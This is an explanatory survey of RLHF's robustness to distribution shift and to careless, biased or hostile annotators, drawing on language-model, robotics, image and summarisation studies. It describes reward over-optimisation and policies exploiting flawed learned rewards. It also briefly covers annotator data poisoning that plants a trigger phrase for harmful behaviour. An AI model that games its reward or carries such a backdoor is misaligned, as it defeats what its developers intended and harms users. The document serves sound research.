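# How robust is RLHF to distribution shift and to biased or hostile annotators?

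## How training on human preferences works, and what can disturb it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the system towards outputs that the second model scores highly. The method suits tasks that are hard to specify but fairly easy to judge, such as answering questions usefully. Researchers used it first on simulated robots and video games, then on text summaries, and it became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022.

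RLHF is one of several stages in training today's language models. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists three kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on web text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate example answers. Preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF, works on style and on qualities that are hard to measure. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Preference fine-tuning uses people's opinions of outputs as its standard of success, so any flaws in those opinions carry over into the training.

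A system trained on human preferences may later be used on inputs, or by people, unlike those in its training. The annotators may also have been careless, biased or hostile, or have disagreed with one another. How much harm these problems do depends on how the training works.

### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant how to descale a kettle, and the developer samples two replies from the model. Reply A says to boil equal parts of vinegar and water, leave the mixture for half an hour, and rinse. Reply B explains what limescale is and recommends "a suitable product". An annotator, meaning anyone whose judgement of an output is used in training, picks A. The two replies and the label marking A as preferred form a preference pair.

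*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this at scale for InstructGPT, whose recipe Lambert treats as standard. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which OpenAI used for SFT. The contractors also ranked four to nine replies to a prompt at a time, and a ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs. The comparisons covered some 33,000 prompts.

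Nobody can pay people to judge every reply that a model produces during training. The next step is therefore to fit a reward model, usually a language model with a new final layer, which gives any reply a single number r. The Bradley-Terry formula links the numbers to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Fitting means finding the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change them.

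Researchers call the system under training the policy, and treat it as a rule that gives each possible reply a probability. Training adjusts those probabilities to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The subtracted term is the KL penalty (for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another). It grows as the policy drifts from its starting model, normally the SFT model, and β sets its weight. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for including it. The reward model is accurate only on replies similar to those it was trained on, and a policy trained without the penalty can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

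This objective has an exact solution. Take each reply's starting probability, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1:

new probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum used for rescaling. Rearranging the objective gives a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the right-hand side of this formula. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match, so the best policy is the right-hand side.

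Suppose A and B are the only possible replies to the kettle question, the starting model gives A 20% of the time, and A scores 1 point higher. With β = 0.5, the formula raises A to 65%. A heavier penalty (β = 2) raises it only to 29%, and a lighter one (β = 0.1) raises it above 99.9%. For a real language model, Z sums over every possible reply, so estimating it takes a great deal of computation. Developers instead approach the solution in steps, using reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO and GRPO, which sample replies from the current policy and reinforce those with high reward.

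Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut by solving the same formula for the reward:

r(y) = β log(new probability of y / starting probability of y) + β log Z

Put this into Bradley-Terry for A and B, and the term with Z, which is the same for both replies, cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β log(new/starting for A) − β log(new/starting for B))

The right-hand side now contains only probabilities that the policy supplies, so a developer can train the policy directly on preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO removes the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption about how annotators choose, so faulty labels still affect the policy. This reference uses "preference-based fine-tuning" for both DPO and reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. Lambert reports that DPO performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning in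 several comparisons, and that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data.

### New inputs, outputs, annotators and settings

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) collected scattered public work on the weaknesses of RLHF into one long list, grouped by whether the problem arises in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. Much of the list concerns distribution shift, a term that covers several kinds of difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives later.

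The shift to new inputs occurs when a user types something unlike the training prompts. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, and requests about code were rare, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the model could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. They looked at examples and did not measure a rate, so we know that preference training can carry over to new inputs, but not how often it does. There is reason to expect failures, because many scoring rules fit the same labels. Reply A may have won because it answered the question, gave steps, or contained a quantity. Casper and colleagues stress that a reward model can learn the wrong rule even when every label is correct.

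Training itself causes a shift by producing new outputs. Annotators rate replies from the starting model, and the policy then moves away from those replies towards whatever scores well. Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores one strange reply 5 points above all others, and the starting model produces that reply one time in a thousand. With β at 0.5, the formula multiplies the reply's odds by about 22,000, which raises its probability to about 96%. Over-optimisation is when the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

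Developers can collect fresh labels on the policy's current outputs. OpenAI did this to a small extent for InstructGPT, where most comparisons came from SFT models and some from PPO models. But Casper and colleagues point out that features the reward model overrates become more common in each new batch, while those it underrates disappear, and annotators cannot correct the scores of features they no longer see. DPO is also exposed to distribution shift, since it usually learns from a fixed set of replies. Lambert notes that it often lowers the probability of both replies in a pair, though it lowers the rejected reply's more. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to replies absent from the data.

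The people judging may change too. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the held-out labellers with 69.6%. A separate set of labellers, who had produced no training data, also preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labellers. These results are reassuring about new individuals but are much weaker evidence about new populations, because OpenAI recruited both sets of labellers through the same vendors, and the paper describes the model as aligned to "a specific group of people".

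Last, the model may move to a new setting, such as from chat to operating software tools. In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, each episode consisted of one prompt, one reply and one score. An agent that edits files or books travel takes many steps, each of which changes what it faces next, and annotators who only compared written replies never judged such actions. Casper and colleagues argue that a policy can fail in a new setting even if every reward in training was correct, because a goal that matched the intended one during training may differ from it later.

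### Error, bias, disagreement and hostility

Annotators make random errors when they are tired or hurried, and pay per item gives them a reason to hurry. If the true gap between replies A and B is 1, careful annotators choose A 73% of the time. If one label in five is then flipped at random, A wins 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 27%, or 64%, of the time. The gap that best fits 64% is about 0.57. A still ranks first, as it would at any flip rate below one half.

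The noise weakens the learned preference and increases the number of labels needed. In the two-reply example with β at 0.5, the noisy gap raises the probability of reply A from 20% to 44%, compared with 65% for the clean gap. A developer who knew the flip rate could compensate with a lower β. By the same arithmetic, being equally sure which reply ranks higher takes roughly three times as many labels. Large gaps shrink the most. Because one label in five is flipped, the fitted gap can never exceed 1.39, and a true gap of 5, such as might separate a harmless reply from a dangerous one, shrinks to 1.36.

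Some training methods allow for this kind of error. Lambert describes a conservative version of DPO that assumes a fixed percentage of labels are wrong, and a related method, IPO, that softens the target. Without such a correction, DPO has trouble with unanimous labels. If A always beats B, the Bradley-Terry model fits the labels exactly only when the gap between their scores is infinite, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whatever the value of β.

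Collecting more labels does not correct a systematic bias. Suppose annotators unknowingly add 1 point for length. Reply C contains everything in A plus three paragraphs on the chemistry of hard water, and it is worse than A by 0.5 because the user has to dig for the method. To the annotators it looks better by 0.5, so they choose it 62% of the time, while unbiased annotators would choose it 38% of the time. With 100 labels, the observed share might fall anywhere between about 52% and 72%. With 10,000, it falls within a percentage point of 62%, and the developer becomes almost certain of the wrong order. If the starting model gives A and C equally often, training with β at 0.5 makes it give C 73% of the time, whereas an accurate reward would have reduced that to 27%.

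The dataset itself may not reveal this. Annotators who share a bias agree with one another, so agreement can be high even when they consistently make the same mistake. Casper and colleagues mention that annotators can prefer evasive or empty replies when they must pick text that satisfies a set of constraints, and that they can approve of confident answers that are false. Most popular open datasets for DPO-style training now use an AI judge instead of people, but this does not guarantee unbiased judgments. Lambert points out that GPT-4 is also biased towards longer answers when it acts as the judge.

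Disagreement between annotators can have exactly the same effect on the formula as random error. A 60–40 split in favour of A produces a fitted gap of about 0.41, whether every annotator wavers or 60% of them always choose A and 40% always choose B. In the second case nobody has made a mistake, and training favours the majority's choice. Splits of this sort may be common. The agreement rates that Casper and colleagues gathered from three well-known RLHF projects range from 63% to 77%, and InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

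Comparisons also record which reply somebody preferred, but not by how much. Casper and colleagues imagine an evaluator who always values one type of action at 1. The evaluator values a second type at 10 in 40% of cases, and at 0 in the rest because they overlook its merits. The second type has a higher average value, 4, but loses most of the comparisons.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that some annotators may have no preference to report. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that the wording and order of questions can shape an opinion on the spot. On this account, when annotators understand the question alike, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort their answers, their disagreement is mostly random error, which averaging removes. A choice between a good reply and a plainly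 bad one probably meets those conditions, but a question about what is harmful or "helpful" may not, since one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting.

In two datasets of human feedback, Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency was biased in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The results therefore depend heavily on which annotators are kept, but those who remain are not necessarily right, because people can be consistently wrong. Carelessness also affects ratings and comparisons differently. Random answers on a 100-point scale pull the average towards the middle, whereas random choices between two replies only narrow the gap between them.

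A hostile annotator chooses labels to make the model worse, or to make it misbehave in response to a trigger. This is one form of data poisoning, the deliberate alteration of training data. In a 2023 survey, Casper and colleagues describe an annotator who prefers harmful behaviour whenever a certain phrase appears. If the phrase is rare, the attack does not need many labels, because they may be all the evidence the reward model has about that phrase. The same number of hostile labels scattered over a whole dataset would hardly change the reward model's scores. Casper and colleagues considered it unclear whether such attacks were feasible.

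The survey also sorts its problems into "tractable" ones, which better methods could handle within RLHF, and "fundamental" ones, which would require some other kind of training. The tractable problems include careless mistakes, poisoned data and the shift caused by training the reward model and the policy together. The fundamental ones include misled annotators, tasks too hard for people to judge, the use of a single reward function for a divided society, and deployment conditions unlike the training data. Casper and colleagues call the boundary soft. The labels are their judgement of what could be fixed in principle, and how common or severe each problem is would have to be measured.

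### What a claim of robustness has to specify

A claim that RLHF is robust means little unless it specifies the disturbance. For example, InstructGPT's good results with new labellers are not evidence of how it would perform with hostile ones, and a method that tolerates randomly flipped preference labels may not protect against a preference for longer responses that many annotators share.

A claim about robustness also has to say how the model was evaluated. Developers often test a reward model indirectly, by training a policy on it and asking people whether they like the result. Casper and colleagues object that human approval then serves as both the training signal and the test, so whatever fools the annotators in training can fool them again in the evaluation. Different tests can also give different results for the same model. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful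 and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests for false answers. On tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on two standard tests of social bias.

The measured benefit of RLHF also depends on which model it is compared with. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. They preferred it to the SFT model 73% of the time, and this comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the preference stage. On some public tests of reading and translation, the first RLHF models did worse than GPT-3 until OpenAI mixed some of the original web-text training back in. Comparison with the SFT model also helps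 explain failures under distribution shift. If both models get worse by the same amount in a new setting, the setting is probably hard for both, but if only the preference-trained model gets worse, preference training is the likelier cause.

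## Robots, video games and image generators trained on human choices

Simulated robots and video games let researchers check preference training against a known reward. An Atari game keeps a score, and a physics simulator can calculate how far a robot has walked. Researchers can hide this true reward during training, so the system learns only from comparisons, and then use it to grade the result. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) gives two reasons for this approach: the grading is objective, and a program can stand in for the annotator by choosing whichever clip earned more points.

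In robustness tests, grading by the true reward avoids the circularity that Casper and colleagues object to, because the grade does not depend on human approval. When a program supplies the labels, researchers can also add one kind of error at a known rate and measure its effect in isolation. But these tests are less realistic, because a game score is far simpler than most things people want from an AI system, and a scripted error may not resemble a human one.

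### Learning from pairs of short clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled learning from comparisons up to modern neural networks. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task and compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. Each comparison took three to five seconds. The reward model scored every moment of each clip, and the two clips' total scores were put into the Bradley-Terry formula. Meanwhile, the agent (the system that acts in the game or simulator) kept training to increase its predicted reward, and the contractors kept receiving clips of its behaviour.

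On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The agents improved substantially on most games, but the Qbert agent trained on human labels never learned to pass the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

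Human labels were usually a little less useful than the same number of error-free labels from a program. On Atari, 5,500 human comparisons often worked about as well as 3,300 program-generated ones, or 40% fewer. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from labeling mistakes, contractors judging the same game differently, and an uneven pace of work that could concentrate the labels on a narrow range of situations. However, each human result comes from a single training run, and one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the robot tasks.

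In a few cases, agents learned better from human choices than from the real score, so a score that measures performance well is not always the best training signal. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely earns points, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking. The agent trained on their choices beat one trained on the real score with a standard algorithm.

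The fitting procedure allowed for careless annotators by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. The reward model therefore never predicted an answer with more than 95% confidence. This keeps occasional wrong labels from shrinking large gaps between predicted rewards.

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the labels at the start of training. A program supplied the labels, and all of them were correct. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which produced extremely long rallies of repeated moves. Early clips show only how a beginner plays, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agent then maximised that part. Since the labels were correct, the failure came entirely from the shift to new outputs, and the remedy was to keep collecting labels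 as the agent changed.

Some of the most striking demonstrations had no true reward. The researchers used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips. They used about 1,300 to teach an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars, which it did for much of the game, although changes in the background confused it. This is one of the few pieces of evidence in this early work on how well a learned preference holds up when the input changes.

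### Annotators with known faults

Real contractors make several kinds of mistake at once. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, separated them by writing simulated annotators, each with one fault:

- A random annotator follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so it often errs when two clips are close in quality and seldom when they are far apart.
- A mistaken annotator gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however large the difference.
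- A short-sighted annotator gives more weight to the end of a clip. Each step counts 10% less than the one after it, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight.
- A skipping annotator declines to answer when both clips are poor.
- An indifferent annotator calls a close pair a tie.

Lee and colleagues tested these annotators on two simulated walking tasks and two simulated robot-arm tasks. The random and mistaken annotators often led to poor performance. The annotators who skipped comparisons or marked ties did not, and on the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, both led to better performance than an annotator who always picked the better clip.

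In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) later measured the effects of most of these faults. The table gives their results for PEBBLE, a successor to the 2017 method. In PEBBLE, the robot first explores without labels so that its early clips are varied. The walking columns give total reward per episode, and the others give the success rate. The last row uses a much higher error rate than B-Pref's 10%.

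| Simulated annotator | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Pressing a button | Hammering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Calls close pairs a tie | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skips pairs of poor clips | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 | 100% | 48% |
| Wrong on 30% of pairs | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since even with correct labels the success rate at hammering had a standard deviation of 45 percentage points across five runs. But the damage from wrong labels is too large and consistent to dismiss as chance. At an error rate of 10%, PEBBLE scored 749 on two-legged walking and 93% on the button task. At 30%, it scored 431 and 22%, even though it had twice as many labels.

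Ties probably help because they pull the scores of two clips together. An annotator who always picks the better clip gives a close pair the same label as a lopsided one, so fitting pushes the close pair's scores too far apart.

The collapse at 30% may have occurred because each pair in these experiments gets only one label. When many annotators judge the same pair, as in the kettle example, random flips weaken a preference without reversing it. With one label per pair, errors average out only if the reward model pools information across similar clips, and a neural network with few labels can memorise the wrong ones instead.

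Label smoothing, a simple remedy for this, helped little. Lee and colleagues trained the reward model towards 95% confidence in every label instead of 100%, and the gain was marginal. Cheng and colleagues also found that label smoothing barely changed PEBBLE's performance when 30% of labels were wrong. The conservative version of DPO that Lambert describes relies on the same idea. These experiments did not test label smoothing on language models, but they are a reason not to count on it when labels are scarce.

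### An accurate reward model that trains a useless robot

Developers often check a reward model by holding back some preference pairs and counting how many it predicts correctly. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that a model can do very well on this check and still produce useless behaviour. They used three simulated robot-arm tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching a person's itch. A program correctly labelled the better attempt in each of 52,326 pairs. The researchers fitted a reward model to these labels, trained a policy on it, and compared that policy with one trained on the true reward.

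| Task | Held-out pairs predicted correctly | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On the reaching task, the learned reward gave the failed policy a score of 45.0 and the successful policy only 3.4. The reinforcement learning algorithm therefore did not cause the failure, since it found behaviour that the reward model rated very highly.

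The feeding task shows how this happens. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, in centimetres. The true reward is higher when |d| is smaller. In nearly all the training attempts the spoon approaches from the front, where d is positive, so "smaller d is better" ranks the attempts just as well as "smaller |d| is better". The two rules differ only once the spoon passes the mouth. At 10 cm behind the mouth, d is −10, which the wrong rule scores higher than d = 0. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the person's head and even past it.

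The held-out pairs could not reveal the error because they came from the same source as the training pairs. Tien and colleagues generated attempts by taking a skilled policy and replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. Almost any sensible rule can rank a skilled attempt above a random one. Reinforcement learning then optimised for the highest score and produced behaviour that neither set contained.

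#### Irrelevant inputs

In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used. The reward model also received joint angles and rotation speeds. In the training data, fast rotation happened to coincide with slightly higher reward, so the model gave it a small positive weight. At ordinary speeds this weight hardly affected the ranking. The trained policy folded its arm and spun so fast that the rotation term outweighed everything else in the predicted reward.

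Tien and colleagues then gradually removed the irrelevant inputs, and performance on this task improved almost in proportion. Removing them did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs. Developers therefore cannot always solve the problem by removing inputs, even when they know which are irrelevant.

More data did not reliably fix the problem. On the feeding task, success rose from 6% with 780 pairs to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. On reaching it rose only from 4% to 10%, and on scratching it never got above about 1%. The exception was a simulated running robot, where the reward model learned to rate good running above bad once it had enough pairs. The robot's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received directly. Preference learning seems safer when the quality that matters is simple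 and visible in the input.

To scratch, the robot has to touch the right spot, move along the skin and not press too hard, all at once. Tien and colleagues tried correct labels, more data, a larger reward model and removing irrelevant inputs, but none of these produced a policy that could do it. Performance improved sharply only when they gave the reward model an extra input indicating whether the robot had scratched.

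#### Wrong labels

Small amounts of label error led to worse policies without lowering the reward model's measured accuracy. One simulated annotator made random errors on fewer than 3% of pairs. The reward model trained on its labels was at least as accurate on held-out pairs as one trained on perfect labels, but it produced a much worse policy. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

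To locate the errors, Tien and colleagues measured the distance between each learned reward and the true reward on the feeding task (0 means the two are equivalent). On the attempts used for fitting, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from clean labels (0.136 against 0.165). In the situations that policies reached during reinforcement learning, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130), so a developer who looked only at the fitting data would have chosen the wrong model.

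Skipping poor pairs also hurt in Tien and colleagues' experiments, whereas Lee and colleagues found it harmless or helpful. The timing of the labels may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues kept collecting labels as the robot learned, so later labels could fill gaps left by skipping. Tien and colleagues fixed the whole dataset in advance, as most DPO training does.

#### Things the reward model cannot see

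Annotators may judge an attempt using information that the reward model does not receive. Tien and colleagues tested this in separate runs on the feeding task, with labels that depended on whether food reached the person's mouth. When the reward model received information about the food, 97% of the trained robot's attempts succeeded. Without it, 4% did, because the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. The task was still possible without seeing the food, since a policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time. The failures came from the learned reward, which, without the food information, put too much weight on the spoon's position and some on joint movements that did not matter.

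One natural defence, similar to the KL penalty for language models, is to penalise the policy for moving away from the training data. Tien and colleagues tried this by training another network to recognise unfamiliar behaviour and subtracting its estimate from the reward. Performance got even worse, because the policy could now exploit errors in that network too. Language-model developers do not face quite the same difficulty, because their starting model supplies exact probabilities and the penalty needs no second learned network. Their models also start from sensible behaviour, while these robots learned from scratch.

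### Finding the wrong labels

Since wrong labels do so much damage, several groups have tried to remove them automatically. Most rely on the observation that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. If a partly trained reward model gives an annotator's answer a very low probability, that answer is more likely than most to be a mistake.

Cheng and colleagues' method, RIME, scores each label by −ln(p), where p is the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's answer. It trains on labels that score below a threshold, reverses those with p below one in a thousand, and leaves out the rest. The threshold starts loose because a robot that is still changing its behaviour produces unfamiliar clips, and the reward model may be wrong about those even when the annotator is right. RIME also pretrains the reward model on a reward for exploring, so that it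 doesn't judge the first labels with random weights.

With 30% of labels wrong, RIME raised PEBBLE's score on two-legged walking from 431 to 741. Success rose from 22% to 80% on the button task and from 9% to 59% on hammering. Much of this gain may come from filtering out suspect labels at all, and not from RIME's particular design, because a simpler rule that drops a fixed share of the worst-fitting labels reached 74% on the button task and did about as well as RIME on four-legged walking.

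Even with filtering, RIME's score on two-legged walking with 500 labels fell from 909 when 10% were wrong to 493 when 30% were. Doubling the number of labels raised the lower score to 741. Tien and colleagues had found that adding labels with the same error rate seemed to make policies worse, but they used no filter and collected no labels during training. More labels can make up for random error, but apparently not under every training procedure.

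Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with five students who had no background in robotics. The students compared clips of a simulated robot, knowing only that it was supposed to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their choices disagreed with a reward function experts had written for the task. RIME learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 of these labels and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. The result is encouraging because the errors came from real people, but the test covered only one task and five annotators, and some of the disagreement may reflect different ideas of a good backflip rather than mistakes.

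*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) uses three reward models. Each selects the 60% of labels that it fits best and passes them to the next model for training. This is meant to avoid the tendency of a single model to confirm its own errors when it selects its own training data. When a program flipped 40% of the labels, about 80% of the selected labels were correct. Out of every 100 labels, the method kept roughly 48 of the 60 correct ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones.

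TREND also gives the robot one to three expert demonstrations, which account for a good part of its success. On the button task with 40% of labels wrong, PEBBLE failed completely. The three-model check alone raised the success rate to about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. Demonstrations help because they provide information that doesn't come from the faulty annotator.

Huang and colleagues then replaced the scripted annotator with Gemini-1.5-Flash, a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) that Google released in 2024. It judged rendered images of the robot, and 36.4% of its labels were wrong on a drawer-opening task. TREND still succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with about 20% for a method that trusted the labels. On hammering and button-pressing tasks, the error rate was as high as 50%, and TREND also struggled. This is expected, because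 labels that are wrong half the time carry no information about which of two clips is better. Newer models may label more accurately.

### When errors follow a pattern

RIME and TREND were developed mainly against a program that flips labels at random, but people are more likely to err on some pairs than on others. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, wrote scripted annotators whose errors depend on what the clips contain. One makes more mistakes when two clips look alike. Another errs depending on how forcefully the robot moves its joints, on the theory that jerky motion is hard for people to judge. A third flips the labels on the pairs the reward model is least certain about.

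The tests covered error rates from 10% to 40% on simulated walking, running and robot-arm tasks. In some settings RIME did much worse with patterned errors than with random ones, and in most settings methods with no filter did better than RIME. The results depended on the pattern, though. On two-legged walking, RIME did better with errors tied to forceful movement than with random ones.

A filter can miss errors on close pairs because correct and wrong labels get similar scores there. If the reward model gives clip A a 95% chance of being better, a correct label scores 0.05 on the −ln(p) scale and a wrong one scores 3.0, so the two are easy to tell apart. If the model gives clip A only a 55% chance, a correct label scores 0.60 and a wrong one 0.80, and no threshold can separate them reliably. Random flipping puts many errors on pairs where one clip is clearly better, and a filter can catch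 those. When an annotator errs on close pairs, the filter can catch few of the errors and may discard correct labels. Each mistake on a close pair also does less harm, which may be why the methods without a filter held up.

Li and colleagues also used language models as annotators and found that the models' errors resembled patterned errors more than random ones. If human errors do too, RIME and TREND would help less with real annotators than their large improvements against random flips suggest. The results from the five students are the only direct evidence on this point, and they support the filter.

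None of these experiments used a physical robot, and most used labels generated by a program. They also tested only some kinds of distribution shift. The policies constantly produced new behaviour, but researchers rarely tested a finished reward model in a changed environment. Lee and colleagues note that B-Pref leaves out new physics and new starting positions, among other things. The simulated errors were accidental, whereas a hostile annotator would pick the most damaging labels, as researchers have done in attacks on control and recommendation systems.

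### Choosing between pictures

Image generators have no true reward because a program can check whether a picture contains three apples, but not whether it is a good picture. Researchers therefore depend on people's choices. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) gathered these for *Pick-a-Pic* through a public web app, where users typed a request, saw two generated images, and picked the one they preferred or declared a tie. The first version of the dataset held more than half a million choices over about 35,000 requests. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead had trained annotators rate and rank images made from other people's requests, which produced 137,000 comparisons.

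Pick-a-Pic collects choices from users who know what picture they had in mind, whereas paid annotators have to guess from the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues found that expert annotators predicted the users' choices 68.0% of the time, and that PickScore, a reward model trained on the dataset, predicted them 70.5% of the time.

Wallace, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, adapted DPO to diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise over many steps. DPO needs the probability of the finished picture, which is impractical to calculate exactly for these models. Their method, Diffusion-DPO, instead adds noise to the preferred and rejected pictures and trains the model to improve more, relative to the starting model, at restoring the preferred one than the rejected one. The team trained Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used open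 model, on 851,000 pairs from a larger version of Pick-a-Pic. Human raters preferred the new model to the original on two separate collections of prompts, in about 70% of comparisons on one of them. The learned preferences thus carried over to new prompts, though these were of the same general kind as the training prompts. A variant trained on labels from a scoring model instead of people performed about as well.

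Image generators can be over-optimised too. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator with reinforcement learning on several rewards. One was PickScore, a scoring model trained on human choices. Another came from a program that checked whether the picture had the right objects in the right number, colour and position, without using human preferences. Training on this reward raised the share of correct pictures from 63% to 95%. Without a KL penalty, training on the program's checks lowered picture quality, and training on PickScore made the pictures for a given request increasingly alike. With a suitable penalty, the scores rose about as high with little of this damage, but training took longer. The quality measurements came mostly from other learned scoring models, which may share some of PickScore's blind spots.

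## Summarisers trained on Reddit posts and tested on news

The robot and game experiments rarely tested a finished system in a new environment. Summarisation researchers have done so several times, and three studies between 2020 and 2026 used the same pair of datasets. The training data come from Reddit, where people often add a short summary to a long post under the heading "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The test data are articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, each with a few human-written highlights that serve as the reference summary. The articles are more formal than the Reddit posts and, on average, more than twice as long.

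### The first test

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started from language models similar to GPT-3, the largest with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They applied SFT using Reddit users' own summaries, collected about 64,000 comparisons from paid labellers, and then trained the models with PPO. The researchers also trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often the labellers agreed with them. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

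On Reddit posts, labellers preferred a small RLHF model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. They preferred those of an SFT model about ten times larger only 43% of the time. Some of the advantage came from the RLHF models' longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered their win rates by about 5 points, to around 65% for the largest model.

The team then had the Reddit-trained models summarise news articles without further training, and labellers rated the summaries on a seven-point scale. The largest RLHF model clearly beat SFT models trained on the same Reddit posts. It came close to a model of the same size that had been fine-tuned on news summaries, although the RLHF model's summaries were only about half as long.

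This is good evidence that preferences learned on Reddit posts carried over to news, but weaker evidence that RLHF transfers better than SFT. The SFT model imitated whatever Reddit users had written, good or bad, whereas the RLHF model also benefited from thousands of hours of careful labelling. Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality example summaries for comparison. Better data may account for some of the difference.

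The news references are also easy to beat, since labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary. This matters for the two later studies, which scored their models by how often a judge preferred the model's summary to the reference.

### Which stage of training helps on news

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues repeated the test with LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta. They compared SFT alone, RLHF with PPO, and best-of-16, which takes 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Best-of-16 uses the reward model without changing the policy, so it helps to show whether a benefit comes from the reward model or from reinforcement learning.

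With GPT-4 as the judge, best-of-16 did best, RLHF second and SFT worst on both Reddit and news. All three did worse on news, by similar amounts. The reward model was nearly as accurate on news as on Reddit, so Kirk and colleagues attribute best-of-16's drop to the SFT model that generated the candidate summaries.

RLHF had a clearer advantage in a separate test on following instructions. On a mildly different set of instructions, performance fell by about the same amount for all three methods. On a harder set, where one request contained several linked steps (summarise the Cold War, explain its outcome, then discuss its significance today), performance fell much less for RLHF than for SFT. This suggests that preference training helps more when the inputs are further from the training data, although the evidence comes from one hard test set and one family of models.

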